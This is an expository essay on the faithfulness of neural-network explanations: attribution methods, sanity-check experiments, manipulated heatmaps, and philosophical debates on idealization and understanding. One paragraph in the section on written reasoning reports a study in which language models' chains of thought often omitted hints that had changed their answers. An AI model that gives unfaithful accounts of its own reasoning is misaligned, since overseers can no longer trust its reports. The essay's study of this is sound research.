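Suppose the first pixel records a signal plus glare from a lamp, and the second records only the glare. The signal and the glare each add either 0 or 0.5 to the brightness, independently and equally often. The task is to recover the signal:

x1 = signal + glare

x2 = glare

f = x1 − x2

This f is always exactly right. A network given only the first pixel could not tell signal from glare when the brightness was 0.5, which is half the time, so it needs the second pixel to remove the glare. But the second pixel alone gives no information about the signal, which is equally likely to be present whether that pixel is bright or dark. Statisticians call such a variable a suppressor.

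When both signal and glare are present, the image is (1, 0.5) and the output is 0.5. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives the pixels scores of 1 and −0.5. The −0.5 correctly describes the network, since brightening the second pixel lowers the output. But it would be wrong to conclude that brightness there is evidence against the signal, or that the second pixel shows part of the object. A doctor who saw a strong score on an empty corner of a scan could make this mistake if the network was using the corner to correct for exposure.

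The version of SHAP that Janzing and colleagues reject does not reliably remove the problem. For the input (1, 0.5), it gives the second pixel a score of 0, because the first pixel's brightness already shows that the signal is present. For (0.5, 0.5), where there is glare but no signal, it gives the second pixel a score of −0.125.

The suppressor's score of −0.5 correctly describes the network, though readers can mistake it for a description of the world. The positive score for the pixel that the copying network ignores is wrong even as a description of the network.

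### What users cannot infer from complete scores

Even people who care only about the network may learn less from importance scores than they expect. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, study a user who sees only the scores and has to decide between two ways the output could respond to moderate changes in one feature, such as rising or falling.

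Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. Their notion of linearity is that if a network just adds up separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function. There are two further conditions:

- The feature can take values on both sides of its current value, and the baseline includes some values outside the neighbourhood that the user is asking about.
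- The class of possible networks is rich enough to include ones that show either behaviour near the input and are piecewise linear, with two pieces, elsewhere. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Under these conditions, any rule for guessing the behaviour from the scores has a limited success rate. If its success on each of the two behaviours is measured on the network where it does worst, the two rates add up to at most 1, which a coin flip also achieves.

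We can see why with a single pixel of brightness 0.5 and a black baseline. Compare these two networks:

A = x

B = 3x − 4·ReLU(x − 0.25)

Networks A and B both output 0 for black and 0.5 for the actual pixel, so any complete method must give the pixel a score of 0.5 in both. If we brighten the pixel to 0.6, A's output rises to 0.6 and B's falls to 0.4. Completeness ties the score to the network's output at the baseline, which may be unrelated to its behaviour near the image. The plain gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B, so it distinguishes them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient always succeeds when the user's question concerns small enough changes, and that methods that are both complete and linear can fail even then.

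The theorem covers the worst case and doesn't show that networks trained on real data behave like B, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a family of simple curves with a randomly drawn coefficient, they proved that the sign of the score is wrong between a quarter and a half of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and tested whether the scores could be used to tell which direction of change in a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. Gradients and LIME sometimes did better on simple tables of data, but on images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method was close to guessing.

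The theorem limits the conclusions people can draw from methods that satisfy its two requirements. Sarpong and Commey instead summarise it as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but integrated gradients satisfies both of the theorem's requirements.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a result closer to their summary, that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof, which a computer has checked, assumes only that different models can do equally well. For example, if every image is all black or all white, a network that copies the first pixel and one that copies the second are equally accurate. A faithful ranking must put the first pixel on top for one network and the second on top for the other, so it changes if retraining produces the other network.

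Bilodeau and colleagues recommend that users decide exactly what they want to know and then run the network repeatedly to test it. To test one feature, they made 20 copies of an input with different values for that feature. Doing this for every pixel of a 50,176-pixel photograph would take about a million runs, which is feasible. But testing pixels one at a time would still miss cases like a logical OR, where the output changes only if two pixels change together.

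### Whether explanation needs a causal model of the world

If users need to settle their question before they choose a method, it matters whether the question is about the network or the world. Karimi argues that explainable AI needs the true causal model of whichever system the question is about. Of the six questions Karimi says explanations try to answer, two are about the data, such as which factors generate it, two are about how the model works, and two are about why it made a particular decision and what would have changed it. An answer counts as "accurate and complete" if it matches what the true structural causal model predicts.

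Karimi then offers two theorems. The first is that the true causal model is sufficient to answer all six questions, assuming, among other things, no unmeasured common causes. The second is that this model is necessary, because any different model will get at least one question wrong.

The necessity theorem assumes that for any two different causal models, at least one of the six questions has different answers. If we grant this and define a correct answer as one that matches the true model, the theorem follows almost immediately. Karimi denies that the result is a tautology and compares the true model to the best possible classifier in statistics, which nobody has but which defines the target. This is a fair defence of having an ideal, but it gives no reason to think that someone with a particular question needs the whole model.

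A causal model that is wrong on one question may be right on others. In the glare example, someone might wrongly believe that the lamp produces the signal. If they knew that f = x1 − x2, they could still work out how any change to either pixel would affect the output. Their false belief would mislead them only if they tried to change the signal by turning off the lamp. For questions about the network, the network itself is the true causal model, and its owner already has it.

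Karimi partly accepts this. In the same paper, Karimi distinguishes questions about the world's causal model, such as why most successful applicants are male, from questions about the network's causal model, and grants that saliency maps may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies. Karimi's claim is most convincing for people who want to act, such as the loan applicant deciding whether a new job would help.

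Answering questions about the network does require some knowledge of the world, because someone has to choose which changes to test. We can't learn from the network that birds sometimes stand on land and sometimes on water, or that no two photographs differ in just one pixel. Wang and Lu needed to know that birds appear in both settings to design their test, but they didn't need a causal model of birds.

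## Whether heatmaps follow the network: the experimental tests

Since about 2017, researchers have tested heatmaps by scrambling networks' weights, deleting high-scoring pixels and doctoring photographs to see whether the scores respond as they should. These tests are meant to measure faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the network computes.

A faithful heatmap may look wrong. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a faithful map highlights the snow. A map that outlines the dog would look better but misrepresent how the network recognises huskies.

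### Testing without a right answer

We usually cannot check a heatmap against the correct one, because nobody has it. Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, call this the ground-truth problem. It arises even for a network that computes OR, about which we know everything, because occlusion and Shapley values give different scores and neither is wrong.

Schuster and Boge suggest checking whether several methods with different weaknesses highlight the same pixels, because the result is then less likely to be an accident of one formula. But they warn that the methods may all agree and still be wrong, so they first want each method to give consistent results across related cases. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, for instance, agree on the white image, but neither distinguishes OR from AND.

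Most experimenters have settled for checking conditions that any faithful map should meet.

### Scrambling the weights

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reasoned that if a map depends on what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. They replaced the weights in a trained network's top layer with random numbers, then those in the next layer down, and so on until all the weights were random. At each stage they measured how similar the new map was to the original. Their measures included rank correlation, which compares how two maps rank the pixels, and SSIM, which compares local patterns in two images.

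Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks can only guess on new images. If a method produces similar maps for them and for properly trained networks, it can't explain how images relate to labels. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses, where an explanation that stays the same after the shuffle can't have explained the diagnosis.

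Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which computes gradients but discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed the same no matter how much of the network the experimenters scrambled. They also closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness and uses no trained network.

The result for integrated gradients depended on how the maps were compared. In the map for a picture of a bird, the bird's outline was still visible after many layers had become random. The rank correlation fell to zero almost at once if the scores kept their signs, but stayed well above zero if the experimenters dropped the signs. The baseline helps explain this. Black pixels always score 0 against a black baseline, so a map of a white digit on a black background shows the digit whatever the weights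 are. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) reports a similar result for relevance propagation, which kept a bird's outline through several random blocks of layers, while a modified version lost most of it.

Later work disputed what these results mean. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the ranking from integrated gradients changed almost completely once the last layer was randomized. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) questioned the choice of task. Maps have few places to differ when an image shows one object on a plain background, so a digit and a shape were combined in one image, and separate networks were trained to name each. Plain and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object the network had to name, and both gave visibly different maps for a network with random weights.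 This evidence gave no reason to prefer one method over the other.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two deeper objections. One is that noise scores very well on these checks. A method that returned fresh random numbers every time would look extremely sensitive to the weights, because its maps from before and after scrambling them would be unrelated. Gradients in deep ReLU networks are noisy, so noise may explain part of their good result.

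The other objection is that a faithful map should sometimes stay the same when the network is scrambled. In OR, the hidden unit is 0 for the white image and stays 0 under any small change to the pixels. If we scramble only the output step, the output near the white image becomes a random weight times 0, plus a random bias. Both gradients are correctly 0 before and after, but a test that rewards change would count this as a failure.

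Binder and colleagues found the same thing in large networks. After they randomised every layer of an image classifier above the twelfth, a lake surface that had been irrelevant in the relevance map stayed irrelevant. In ResNet-34, which has shortcuts that carry values past each block of layers, randomising one layer left the network's scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals. They also compared the methods by covering parts of images. In this test, guided backpropagation and several versions of relevance propagation, which do badly when the weights are randomised, did substantially better than gradients and integrated gradients.

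Weight randomisation is therefore good for detecting methods that ignore the network, but poor for ranking the rest. Sarpong and Commey describe passing the test as necessary but not sufficient. Researchers still use it in this limited way. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, applies it as a complementary check and acknowledges its shortcomings.

### Shifting the input

In 2017 Pieter-Jan Kindermans and colleagues added a constant to every pixel of the input and adjusted the biases of the network's first layer to cancel it. The new network gives the same output for the shifted image as the old one gave for the original.

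We can do this to AND by storing black as −1 and white as 0, instead of 0 and 1. The formula becomes ReLU(x1 + x2 + 1), which still outputs 1 for the white image, and the gradient for each pixel is still 1. But "input times gradient", a common score that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value, drops from 1 to 0 for each pixel. Integrated gradients also drops, from 0.5 to 0 for each pixel, if the analyst keeps a baseline of zeros, because zero now stands for white.

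We can fix integrated gradients by choosing the baseline according to what it depicts. A black baseline is (−1, −1) under the new coding, and using it returns the scores to 0.5 each. For integrated gradients, then, the test detects a poorly chosen baseline. This fix isn't available for input times gradient, because its implicit baseline is always the number zero.

### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

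If a heatmap is faithful, removing the pixels it ranks highest should quickly lower the probability of the predicted class. A deletion curve plots this probability as pixels are removed in order of their scores, so a low area under the curve is good. An insertion curve starts from a blurred or blank image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a high area is good.

Heatmaps can do well on these curves. For a network that recognises Bangla sign language, *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) reports that, over 200 images, Grad-CAM had an average deletion area of 0.081, against 0.211 for a random order, and an insertion area of 0.888, against 0.605. A variant called Grad-CAM++ produced sharper maps that fitted tightly around the fingers but were less faithful: the network's confidence almost vanished when it was given only the highlighted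 region. A random order is a weak baseline, however, because it removes scattered pixels and leaves their neighbours visible, whereas Grad-CAM removes whole regions.

*What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) uses a stricter comparison on vision transformers, which split an image into patches and pass information between them. It removes 196 patches one at a time, once from most to least important and once in reverse, and subtracts the area under one resulting curve from the area under the other. A method that ranks patches at random should score about 0. On ImageNet photographs, four methods scored between 0.27 and 0.38.

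These tests have the same weakness as the grey square over the dog's face, because the alteration itself may lower the output. Sara Hooker and colleagues tried to fix this in a 2019 benchmark. They removed the top-ranked pixels from every training and test image, trained a new network on what remained, and measured how much accuracy it lost. Even with 90% of pixels removed at random, a retrained ResNet-50 classified about 64% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with about 77% for intact ones. Removing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest lowered accuracy no more than removing pixels at random. Only some methods that combine many noisy copies of a map did clearly better than random ranking.

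But retraining changes the network that the map was supposed to explain. In the earlier example, the network copies the first pixel of images that are all black or all white. If we remove that pixel and retrain, the new network can read the second pixel instead with no loss of accuracy, so the test rates the faithful map as useless. The experiment measures how much information the top-ranked pixels contain that the other pixels don't. This is useful for studying the data, but it doesn't show which pixels the original network used.

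A method can also do well on such tests by producing maps whose patterns themselves trigger the target class. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) examined maps optimised directly for their effect on the output. Without further constraints, these maps made the network output the target class from an all-black image in 93% to 100% of cases, across six networks. Constraints on the optimisation reduced the rate to 0.1%, so anyone using optimised maps should run the black-image check.

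### Altering the image so that only the map changes

In 2017 Amirata Ghorbani and colleagues searched for changes to a photograph that a person would not notice and that would keep the predicted label the same but give a very different heatmap. In 2019 Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues altered images so that the heatmap resembled a picture they had chosen, while the network's output hardly changed. In one example the heatmap became a line of text stating that the explanation had been manipulated.

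The same thing happens on a small scale with OR. For the image (0.5, 0.49), the output is 0.99 and the gradients are 1 and 1. For (0.5, 0.51), the output is 1 and the gradients are 0 and 0. The two images look identical and their outputs differ by 0.01, but one map is fully lit and the other is blank because the function's slope changes abruptly between them. Dombrowski and colleagues traced the problem to this kind of sharp bending, and showed that smoothing the network's ReLUs before computing the map makes the map harder to manipulate.

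Both gradient maps are correct. The slope changes at the crease, so the instability comes from the network, and a map that stayed the same would be less faithful. Integrated gradients hardly changes for this image because it averages gradients along the whole line from black. A doctor or a court may still have good reason to reject an explanation that someone can alter without leaving a visible trace, even if it describes the slopes accurately.

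A heatmap can also be stable because it carries little information. In the benchmark *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) added small disturbances to images and measured how much each map changed. The most stable method on a standard vision transformer was attention rollout, which multiplies together the weights that patches give one another in successive layers. Its maps were nearly uniform and did a poor job of locating the object.

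### Whether the methods agree on current networks

Most of the evidence so far comes from convolutional networks. Nishankar and colleagues compared 13 methods for eight image classifiers, ranging from ResNet-50 to several newer vision transformer designs, on the same 1,000 images. They ranked the methods on each network by the Pointing Game, which checks whether the highest-scoring pixel falls inside a box drawn around the object. The average correlation between the rankings on different networks was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The correlation between ResNet-50 and one of the newer designs was only 0.17.

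A method that works well on one network can do poorly on another. Grad-CAM's peak fell inside the box for 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on the newer EfficientViT-B2, where a random point would have fallen inside it 61% of the time.

Even the high scores were less informative than they seemed, because objects in these photographs are usually large and central, so almost any compact map centred on the image does well. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) found in *HiLRP* that using the same central blob for every image gets a nearly perfect Pointing Game score on such datasets. They also found that relevance propagation, extended naively to the newer designs, could lose all its relevance on the way back through the layers and still produce a map that passed. When the benchmark instead measured how much of each map lay within the object's exact outline, no method placed more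 than 60% of its scores there, compared with 18% for a random map.

The Pointing Game is also flawed as a test of faithfulness because it checks whether a heatmap matches people's judgments of where the object is. If a network relies on the background, a faithful heatmap should score poorly.

Faithfulness correlation, which is meant to measure faithfulness directly, did no better. It masks small random sets of pixels and checks whether the output falls most when the masked pixels have high scores. Its average for every method on every network lay between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test found no significant difference between methods (p = 0.57). The measure is probably too weak to detect a difference, though the methods could all be equally unfaithful. Each image had 20 trials instead of the software's default of 100, and each trial masked only 224 pixels. Modern networks tolerate a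 good deal of masking, so the output may have barely changed. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to these settings.

Another comparison, *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026), found that most gradient-based maps changed only slightly when the experimenters shuffled the pixels, which destroyed the picture's layout.

### The horse and the source tag

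The best-known success for heatmaps is a case Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues reported in 2019, in which a classifier recognised horses by a photographer's tag. The classifier, an older type of model than a deep network, did well on a standard collection of photographs. When the researchers applied relevance propagation to its answers, the heatmaps for many of the horse pictures highlighted a line of text in a lower corner that named the source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection had such a tag. Removing the tag from a picture stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made it answer "horse".

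Accuracy figures would never have revealed this, because the test photographs had the same tags as the training ones. Nobody had suspected the tag. Heatmaps take only a few seconds to compute, so they can be worth having even if most of them are wrong, provided that someone checks what they suggest.

It is unclear how much the heatmap contributed, because the text might have been highlighted in any classifier's map. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this with 9,600 pictures of cats and dogs. For one group of networks, they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so the watermark helped to predict the answer. A second group saw it on half of the pictures of each animal, so it carried no information. A third group never saw it in training.

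The first group learned the shortcut. Their score for telling dogs from cats, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer informative. Clark and colleagues then computed heatmaps with five methods, including integrated gradients and the two versions of relevance propagation used in the horse case, and compared the average heatmap score inside the watermark with the average over the whole image.

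In all three groups, this ratio was about 2 when the watermark was present and about 1 when it was absent. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether the watermark had been informative in training explained 2% to 3%. An edge detector gave a similar pattern. When Clark and colleagues reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had the high numbers, several methods gave the watermark less importance than the rest of the picture. This reversal is a more natural version of the shift that Kindermans and colleagues made. Clark and colleagues conclude that visual salience, meaning brightness and sharp edges, affects the maps far more than usefulness for the task does.

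Their result is strong evidence against using these heatmaps to find shortcuts without further checks. A developer looking at the maps would have suspected the same fault in all three groups of networks, but only one group had it.

This experiment is weaker evidence that the maps misrepresent the networks. A network may respond to a watermark that carries no information, either because it has to subtract the watermark from the picture, like the suppressor pixel that records glare, or because it has never seen one before. The third group's score fell slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87, when half the test pictures had watermarks, so those networks were reacting to them. To find out whether the maps exaggerated the reaction, one would have to erase the watermark from each picture and compare the change in output with the heatmap scores. Clark and colleagues also dropped the signs of the scores, which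 hid the differences in Adebayo and colleagues' experiment. A watermark that consistently pushes towards "dog" might stand out from one that pushes either way. They also tested only one type of convolutional network and used the methods' default settings. Most people use these settings, but they don't give the methods' best results.

Lapuschkin and colleagues' discovery still holds because they tested it by editing the pictures. They used the heatmap to choose what to edit, and the edits established that the classifier used the tag.

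### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis of the time. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity appeared to track the emotions in the photographs. It tested a very large number of spots without allowing for some matching by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem. If a method finds a convincing explanation in a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, then finding one in a trained network proves little. The paper's example uses BERT, a language model, with all its weights replaced by random numbers. Probes trained on this network's internal values could still tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance.

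The proposed remedy is to use random networks as the standard of comparison. The analyst picks a number that measures how good an explanation is, computes it for the trained network, and repeats the whole procedure on B copies of the network with random weights. The test then gives:

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, just under the usual threshold of 0.05.

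The paper ran the test on probes, using 100 random copies of the network. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews beat guessing at every layer of the trained BERT, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on random copies at any layer. Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, beat the random copies only in the middle layers. Much of the information was already in the input words and survived passing through random layers. Probes for the geographical position of places did clearly better on the last layers of a trained model than on random ones, so the test can also confirm a finding.

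For heatmaps, the paper suggests measuring how well the scores match the actual effects of interventions. This would deal with Binder and colleagues' complaint about noise, since random scores wouldn't match the effects of interventions on any network. But a network with random weights still computes something, and some pixels affect its output more than others. A perfectly faithful method would describe the random copies as accurately as the trained network, so it would score no better on the trained network than on the copies.

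The comparison therefore suits claims about what a network has learned, such as "this layer represents sentiment", but not the claim that certain pixels influenced one output, which can be true of a random network. For that claim, the better control is a random or fixed map tested on the same network. The paper accepts that several controls are possible, depending on the question, and that passing the test is a low bar. The deeper problem, according to the paper, is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same evidence equally well. This problem also affects circuits, the simplified accounts of a network's internal mechanism.

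### Written reasoning

Language models offer another kind of reduced explanation, the reasoning they write out before an answer. This reasoning is easy to read but can leave out what produced the answer, which experimenters can check by changing the question. In 2025 Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that an expert favoured a certain option, and picked out the cases where the hint changed the answer to the one it suggested. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. Both models have since been replaced, and the rates for newer models may be different. A hint that appears in the reasoning is a good lead, but the absence of a factor is poor evidence that it had no influence. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey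 of research on networks' internal mechanisms, accordingly treats the validation of models' reports about themselves as a separate problem.

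## Whether a false simplification can give understanding

A heatmap could pass every faithfulness test and still be a drastic simplification, since it reduces billions of operations to one number per pixel. Stand-in models, such as the linear formulas that LIME fits, can also give outputs that the network would never give. In philosophy, factivity is the requirement that an explanation contain nothing false. Under a strict version, much of explainable AI does not explain anything. Defenders of explainable AI reply that physicists use assumptions they know to be false to understand gases.

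### Rudin's argument from fidelity

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, puts the objection in one sentence: "Explanations must be wrong." By an explanation Rudin means a second, simpler model that is supposed to reproduce most of a black box's behaviour. The argument has four steps:

1. A simpler model that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so nobody would need the black box.
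2. Any simpler model that people keep alongside a black box therefore disagrees with it on some inputs.
3. The people who use the simpler model don't know which inputs those are.
4. They therefore can't trust the explanation or, by extension, the black box.

If the two models agree 90% of the time, Rudin points out, a tenth of the explanations are wrong.

The first two steps are sound for models that stand in for the whole network, but an explanation need not do that. It can be incomplete without being false. For example, "If the total brightness is at least 1, the output is 1" is always true of OR, but it can't replace OR because it doesn't cover the darker images. The third step is open to doubt even for stand-in models, because a model that is wrong a tenth of the time can still be useful to someone who knows when it is wrong.

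Rudin has another objection that applies even when the stand-in makes no errors. Suppose a model uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. In American data both are correlated with race, so a stand-in that used race could reproduce most of the predictions. Its explanation would then be that the model predicted defendants' arrest because they were Black, although the model never used race. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica may have made this mistake when it alleged that COMPAS, a proprietary risk score, depended on race.

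Suppose two pixels always have the same value, and a network copies the first to its output. A formula that uses only the second pixel will always match the network's output, but it misidentifies the pixel that determines that output.

Rudin suggests calling simplified models of a network "summaries of predictions", a name that implies nothing about how the network works. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin recommends using models that people can understand directly instead of black boxes.

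Heatmaps, by contrast, can be accurate and convey very little. In one of Rudin's examples, the map of evidence that a photograph shows a Siberian husky looks almost the same as the map of evidence that it shows a transverse flute. Researchers often publish only the map for the correct class, so readers don't see the similarity.

### Páez and Elgin on useful falsehoods

Páez agrees with Rudin that stand-in models are always false, but concludes that the field should aim for understanding, which, unlike explanation, does not require truth.

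Philosophers disagree about how much falsehood an account can contain and still give understanding. Moderate factivists, as Páez describes them, accept false details as long as the central claims are true. The philosopher Catherine Elgin is more permissive and, in *True Enough* (2004), defends "felicitous falsehoods", which depart from the facts but give people access to features that the falsehoods and the facts share. A model may be true enough for a purpose because it is nearly right, because its errors are irrelevant, or because it fails only in cases that nobody cares about. In *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods* (2022), Elgin adds that modellers ought to leave some things out, since too much information hides patterns. In a later book, also called *True Enough*, Elgin rules out arbitrary falsehoods by requiring a "tether" that connects the account as a whole to the facts.

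The usual counterexample comes from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard. Someone who believes that vandals burned down their house, when the cause was faulty wiring, doesn't understand why the house burned down. Páez answers with the example of an engineer who uses Newtonian physics to work out why a bridge collapsed. Newton's theory is strictly false, but it would be odd to say that the engineer can't understand the collapse.

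The homeowner is wrong about the cause of the fire, which is the thing in question, while the engineer is wrong about something in the background, and the resulting error is far too small to affect the answer. By this standard, a heatmap that highlights the wrong pixels is like the homeowner's story about vandals, and one that rounds a tiny score down to zero is like the engineer's use of Newtonian physics.

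We can test Elgin's idea on the small networks. The linear stand-in for OR was 1/3 + (x1 + x2)/2, and the corresponding one for AND is (x1 + x2)/2 − 1/3.

| Image | OR | Formula for OR | AND | Formula for AND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0, 0) | 0 | 1/3 | 0 | −1/3 |
| One white pixel | 1 | 5/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| White (1, 1) | 1 | 4/3 | 1 | 2/3 |

Both formulas are false, and neither gives a single correct output in the table. But neither is off by more than 1/3 on any image. Someone who knows this, and knows that black-and-white images always give 0 or 1, can work out every output correctly. For example, the formula for OR gives 5/6 for an image with one white pixel. The true output must be 1, because 0 is more than 1/3 away from 5/6.

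By contrast, the Shapley values of 0.5 for the white image are exactly correct under their own definition, but they can't be used to predict whether the output will change if one pixel turns black. In this case the false formulas support better predictions than the true scores, so the quality of a simplification can't depend on truth alone.

This supports Páez's claim that understanding can involve falsehood, but not Páez's main reason for it. That reason is that nobody can produce a true account of a black box, but anyone who has the weights can produce one.

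Páez favours stand-in models that cover a range of inputs, because these models let people reason about how the parts of a system depend on one another. The argument is not a defence of heatmaps, since saliency maps and LIME give only a functional understanding of the network. Páez argues that people who change an input and watch the output are generalising from a few cases, and that settling for this means trusting the network like an oracle.

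### What the ideal gas law gets wrong

Almost everyone in this debate appeals to the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure P, volume V and temperature T to the amount of gas n, with R a constant. *Non-Factive Understanding*, by the philosophers Doyle, Egan and colleagues, locates the falsehood in the law's derivation from the behaviour of molecules. The law itself describes only quantities that we can measure in the laboratory.

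The derivation starts from a sum over every state the gas could be in, with E the energy of the state and k a constant:

Z = Σ e^(−E/kT)

If the N molecules don't interact, this sum splits into N identical factors, one per molecule. Each factor is proportional to the volume, because a molecule in a larger container has more places to be. So Z is proportional to V^N, and the pressure follows from how ln Z changes with volume:

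PV = V·kT·(d ln Z/dV) = V·kT·(N/V) = NkT

This is the ideal gas law, since Nk equals nR. But real molecules do interact. Doyle and colleagues point out that assuming they don't even contradicts the rest of the derivation, because without some interaction a gas would never settle into a state with a definite temperature and pressure.

They argue that the false assumption still provides understanding. It keeps the calculation short enough to show that the law comes from the proportionality to V^N, and it makes clear that the interactions are irrelevant at low density. If we included the interactions, a sum over the positions of all the molecules would replace V^N and obscure that proportionality. Their condition for non-factive understanding is that replacing the falsehood with something more accurate would not improve our understanding, and they think the gas law meets it.

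Their opponents, the quasi-factivists, say that the understanding comes from a truth about the falsehood, that it is approximately true. Doyle and colleagues reply that saying it is three o'clock at 3:01 is approximately true, but "the molecules do not interact" is not, because molecules interact in every gas. The assumption can be useful even where it is plainly wrong. Physicists who treat liquid helium as a gas of non-interacting particles predict that it will change into a new phase at 3.3 degrees above absolute zero, and it actually does so at 2.17 degrees.

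Whichever side is right, physicists can also use a more accurate theory to work out when the falsehood is harmless. They can add correction terms for the interactions, which shrink as the density falls. They have also measured how far real gases depart from the law. For air at about room temperature, the law is accurate to about 1% up to a hundred times atmospheric pressure, but at five hundred times, the air takes up over 30% more space than the law predicts.

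### Heatmaps as idealized models

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses the comparison with science to answer what he calls the rationalization objection. In 2021 Boris Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that explanations produced after the fact give only "ersatz understanding" of a black box. Fleisher restates the objection as three premises: explanation models compute a different function from the network, they match its outputs imperfectly, and a model with both features probably doesn't provide significant understanding.

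Fleisher accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, because successful scientific models have both features. One of his examples is a biological model of why vampire bats share blood with hungry neighbours. It treats sharing as a repeated game between two players and assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. No bat population is like this, but the model shows how animals can benefit from helping those who will help in return.

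According to Fleisher, idealizations make such models simple enough to grasp, mark some factors as unimportant, and suppress some real causes so that others stand out. He argues that LIME does all three. He grants that simplicity alone proves little, since anyone can write down a simple falsehood.

Marking factors as unimportant is harder to carry over. Fleisher says that it works by giving a factor a value so plainly false that any competent user recognises it as a signal. Physicists who read that molecules don't interact know that they do, so they take the assumption to mean that the interactions don't matter here. But when LIME greys out part of a photograph, most viewers don't know that the network may have used that part, so they take it to have had no influence at all.

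Fleisher's claim is limited. He concedes that the methods often disagree with one another and can be manipulated, and that successful uses may currently be rare. He argues that explanation models should meet the same standards as other scientific models, such as fitting the evidence and making useful predictions. If so, the faithfulness experiments matter a great deal, because explanation models would have to fit their results.

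### What plays the part of the pressure limit

Mittelstadt and colleagues also compare explanation methods to scientific models, but they add that the people who use an approximation must know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Otherwise it is "at best" incomprehensible and "at worst misleading". The gas law meets this condition, but most heatmaps don't.

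The philosopher Mary Hesse distinguished three kinds of analogy between a model and its target. Positive analogies are the properties the model is known to share with its target, negative analogies are those it is known not to share, and neutral analogies are those nobody has checked. For the gas law, physicists have sorted most properties into the first two groups. When a heatmap of a photograph comes with no further information, most of what it suggests is still unchecked.

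For OR we can supply the missing limit. The gradient scores for the white image are both 0, which means that small changes make no difference as long as the total brightness stays at or above 1. The condition x1 + x2 ≥ 1 serves the same purpose as the limit on pressure, and we can state it because we know the whole formula.

LIME offers a partial substitute, since its users can measure how well the linear model fits the altered copies of the image. On the usual scale, where 1 is a perfect fit, the LIME models of the white image with halved weights score 0.5 for OR and 0.8 for AND. The low score for OR is a useful warning, but because it is an average, it doesn't show where the model fails. The model's prediction for OR is too high by 1/9 at the white image and by 4/9 at the black one.

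An engineer can tell from pressure and temperature alone whether the gas law will work in a particular tank. But a photograph has tens of thousands of pixel values, and nobody has found two or three quantities that indicate when a heatmap stops applying. Researchers could still test a given heatmap by changing the image in ways that matter to its users and recording how far the output differs from what they would expect from the scores, but they would have to do this separately for each network, and perhaps for each image.

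### Telling an idealization from a deception

In *SIDEs*, the philosopher Emily Sullivan (2024) looks for a general way to separate acceptable distortions from unacceptable ones. She contrasts the gas law with a model that the Dutch health institute RIVM used in 2021 to measure nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model limited the spread of nitrogen from roads to 5 kilometres but let nitrogen from farms travel much further. This put a disproportionate share of the blame on farms, and the distortion was later removed. The idealization was bad because it altered something that made a large difference to the question people were asking.

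On the account of idealization that Sullivan adopts, from the philosopher Michael Strevens, a model may distort only the factors that make no difference to the result. Sullivan considers three ways of turning this into a test for explanation methods:

- **Map:** the explanation model gives the same output as the network for every input.
- **Elimination:** removing any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant leaves the network's decision unchanged.
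- **Prob:** one of the other rules holds with at least some chosen probability.

Map is the familiar requirement of fidelity, which current methods don't meet. Sullivan cites a comparison in which the best method only approached 85% agreement with the black box. Meeting Map wouldn't be enough, as Rudin's example about race shows. Prob may suit developers looking for bugs, but a probable reason is of little use to someone who wants the actual reason for a decision.

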